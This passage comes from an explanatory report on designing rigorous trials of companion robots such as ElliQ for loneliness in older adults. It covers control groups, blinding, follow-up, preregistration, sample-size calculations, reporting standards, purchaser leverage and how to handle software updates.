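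The comparison group should get something worthwhile. Elizabeth Broadbent told Demaitre that the next step for ElliQ would be a trial with "half with ElliQ and half with something else". The best alternative depends on the question. Comparing the robot with a tablet that has the same games, reminders and video calls would show what the robot's body and manner add. In a comparison of this kind by Broadbent's group, people with the robot were more likely to follow instructions for exercise and relaxation. Comparing the robot with phone calls would show whether it is a good use of money. New York paid about $1,700 per robot over two years, or $71 a month, which would buy about three and a half hours of calls if callers cost $20 an hour. If the calls worked as well, an agency could choose by other criteria, such as which service people prefer.

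Participants will know what they received, but the people assessing them can be kept unaware of it. An interviewer could phone from a separate office, or a clinician could see participants by video with the robot out of view. Both should ask participants not to mention the robot. At the end, they should guess each person's group so that readers can judge whether the concealment worked. In the Tokyo trial, staff from the company providing the service handed out the questionnaires when they set up and collected the robots. Participants filled in the forms themselves, which helps, but some may still have wanted to please the staff. The trial's recruitment flyer was better designed. It invited people to talk with a robot without stressing loneliness, which gave them less reason to expect a particular result.

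Trials should follow people for at least six months while they have the robot, so that its novelty can wear off, and continue after it is removed. Experts whom Alma Economics consulted recommended following people for at least three to four months after a programme ends. The telepresence study's planned follow-up is nearly that long, because the robot is due to leave the home after 12 weeks and loneliness is due to be measured at the start and after 6, 12 and 24 weeks.

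Taking a robot away could distress someone attached to it. Before people agree to take part, researchers should tell them when they will have to return the robot. Researchers should also check on them in the weeks after they return it and let them have it back after the last questionnaire. If only people who wanted to give up their robots did so, researchers would learn little about everyone else.

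The analysis must include everyone assigned to a group, even people who returned the robot in the first week, so researchers must keep measuring people who no longer have a robot. The Tokyo analysis left out five of its 73 participants. If their loneliness had not changed, the difference between the groups would have been about 2.9 points instead of 3.1, so the omission probably mattered little.

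Researchers should register the main outcome, the threshold for improvement and the analysis before enrolling anyone. If a robot has no effect and a trial tests 12 independent outcomes at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Researchers can still explore other outcomes if they label them as exploratory, as Murayama and Takase did with their question on how often people laughed, which wasn't in their registered plan.

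Makers may supply robots and technical support, but someone else should pay for the trial, hold the data and decide when to publish. The contract should require publication within, say, a year of the last follow-up, to avoid a repeat of the ElliQ trial, which is complete but still has no posted results.

If a maker claims that recognising emotion contributes to the benefit, the trial needs another group whose robot uses a sham signal.

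### How many people?

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection.

| True effect (d) | UCLA points if the SD is 10 | Needed in each group | To recruit if 20 percent don't finish |
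|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 63 | 79 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 163 | 204 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 251 | 314 |

Comparing the robot with a good alternative, such as phone calls, takes a larger trial, because halving the difference between groups quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. If phone calls provided half of a 3.1-point benefit, the robot's advantage over them would be 0.155 standard deviations, and the trial would need about 650 people in each group.

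Adjusting for people's starting scores multiplies these numbers by 1 − r², where *r* is the correlation between starting and final scores. A correlation of 0.7 reduces 163 to 83 and 650 to about 330. The correlation might be lower over six months, so researchers should not plan on a larger reduction.

Some agencies would find it easier to assign whole welfare centres than individuals, since neighbours may resent seeing only some people get a robot. But people at the same centre tend to have similar results, so each person adds less information and the trial needs more people. With 20 people per centre and a correlation of 0.02 between results at the same centre, the number needed in each group rises by 38 percent, from 163 to 225.

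### Existing standards

Three existing standards cover parts of this. The most specific is the Checklist for Assessing Robot Effectiveness (CARE), which Mehrabi and Ghezelbash proposed in 2025 after finding that many studies left out basic information. Researchers using it would report who took part (including their cognitive status and living arrangements), what the robot did, how they measured the outcome, how many people dropped out, and the full results before and after. This would make future meta-analyses much easier. But the checklist covers control conditions only "if applicable", so a before-and-after study with no control group could meet every item and still not show that the robot worked. Their summary of the checklist doesn't mention adverse events or the accuracy of emotion recognition.

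CONSORT-AI, which an international group published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers must identify the software version, explain how it handles poor-quality input and describe how people use its output. They must also report any analysis of its errors or explain why they did none. For a companion robot, this would mean reporting how often the camera failed to find a face and what the robot said when it misjudged a mood. Like CARE, CONSORT-AI sets standards for reporting trials but does not require makers to run them.

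NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use, has an evidence standards framework that comes closer to a buyer's requirement. It sorts digital technologies by what they do and sets a higher standard of evidence for those that treat or diagnose a condition than for those that only provide information or support. NICE revised it in 2022 to cover AI. The framework is not legally binding, and a robot sold only for company might fall into a less demanding group or outside the framework altogether. A buyer could avoid this gap by basing the required evidence on the maker's claims. A robot advertised as reducing loneliness or depression would then need a controlled trial, while one advertised as playing music and giving reminders would not.

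### Who could require better evidence?

Public purchasers have the most direct influence because they can put the requirements in a contract. New York's Office for the Aging or a Korean municipality could make a second order depend on results from the first. Either could also insist on access to the data and the right to publish unfavourable findings. Small municipalities can't each run a trial, but several could pool their clients and use the same questionnaires.

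Insurers could do the same before paying for a robot. Washington's Medicaid programme already has a reimbursement code for ElliQ and could make it temporary until trial results are available. Doctors seem likely to support such a condition. Duke Today reports that in a survey of 307 care providers in Europe and the United States, 70 percent of doctors thought insurers should cover companion robots if they prove effective.

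Regulators have less scope because a robot sold for company generally isn't a medical device, but advertising law still applies. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading advertising, says in its 2022 guidance on health products that companies generally need randomised controlled trials to support claims of health benefits. Reducing depression clearly counts as a health benefit, but whether relieving loneliness does is open to argument.

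### Cost, delay and changing software

Cost is a serious objection for university researchers, as Broadbent told Demaitre, but less so for an agency that is buying robots anyway. At New York's price, 204 robots would cost about $350,000, a quarter of what the state budgeted for its programme. A trial would add the cost of interviewers, clinicians and the phone calls for the comparison group.

A trial need not keep lonely people in their eighties waiting just for the sake of research, because agencies rarely deliver all their robots at once. New York planned to place 834 and had placed just over 300 after 16 months, so many recipients would have had to wait anyway, and a lottery could have decided the order.

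In a staggered roll-out, the agency first finds clients who want a robot and measures their loneliness. It then gives a randomly chosen half their robots straight away and the rest after six months, and measures everyone's loneliness again just before the second delivery. The Tokyo trial used this design over four weeks, and Murayama and Takase report that 33 of the 37 people in the delayed group later provided scores from before and after their own time with the robot. If New York had done this with all 834 recipients and lost a fifth of them to follow-up, it could have detected an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, or about 2 points on the UCLA loneliness scale.

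A staggered trial can't measure the robots' effects in the second year, because by then everyone has one. People may also be disappointed at having to wait, which could make the robots look better than they are. Regular phone calls to the second group during the wait would reduce the disappointment and provide an active control. Case managers should be able to exempt someone in urgent need from the lottery, as long as they decide before the draw and the researchers report how many people were exempted.

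Changing software is harder to deal with. ElliQ's makers update it every three to four weeks, so a six-month trial would span six to eight updates. Buyers get a product that keeps changing, so they need a trial of the product as its maker maintains it, with a record of which version each person had and when. For most updates, a company would then have only a weak case for dismissing a poor result because it came from an old version. The maker could freeze the parts that matter most during the trial, such as the emotion recognition and the language model, and still fix faults and security problems.

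A major change, such as replacing scripted replies with a language model, calls for new evidence. The agency could randomly assign new users to the old or new version and compare their UCLA loneliness scores after six months, and it wouldn't need another group without a robot. However, detecting a small difference between two robots would take many more people than comparing a robot with none.
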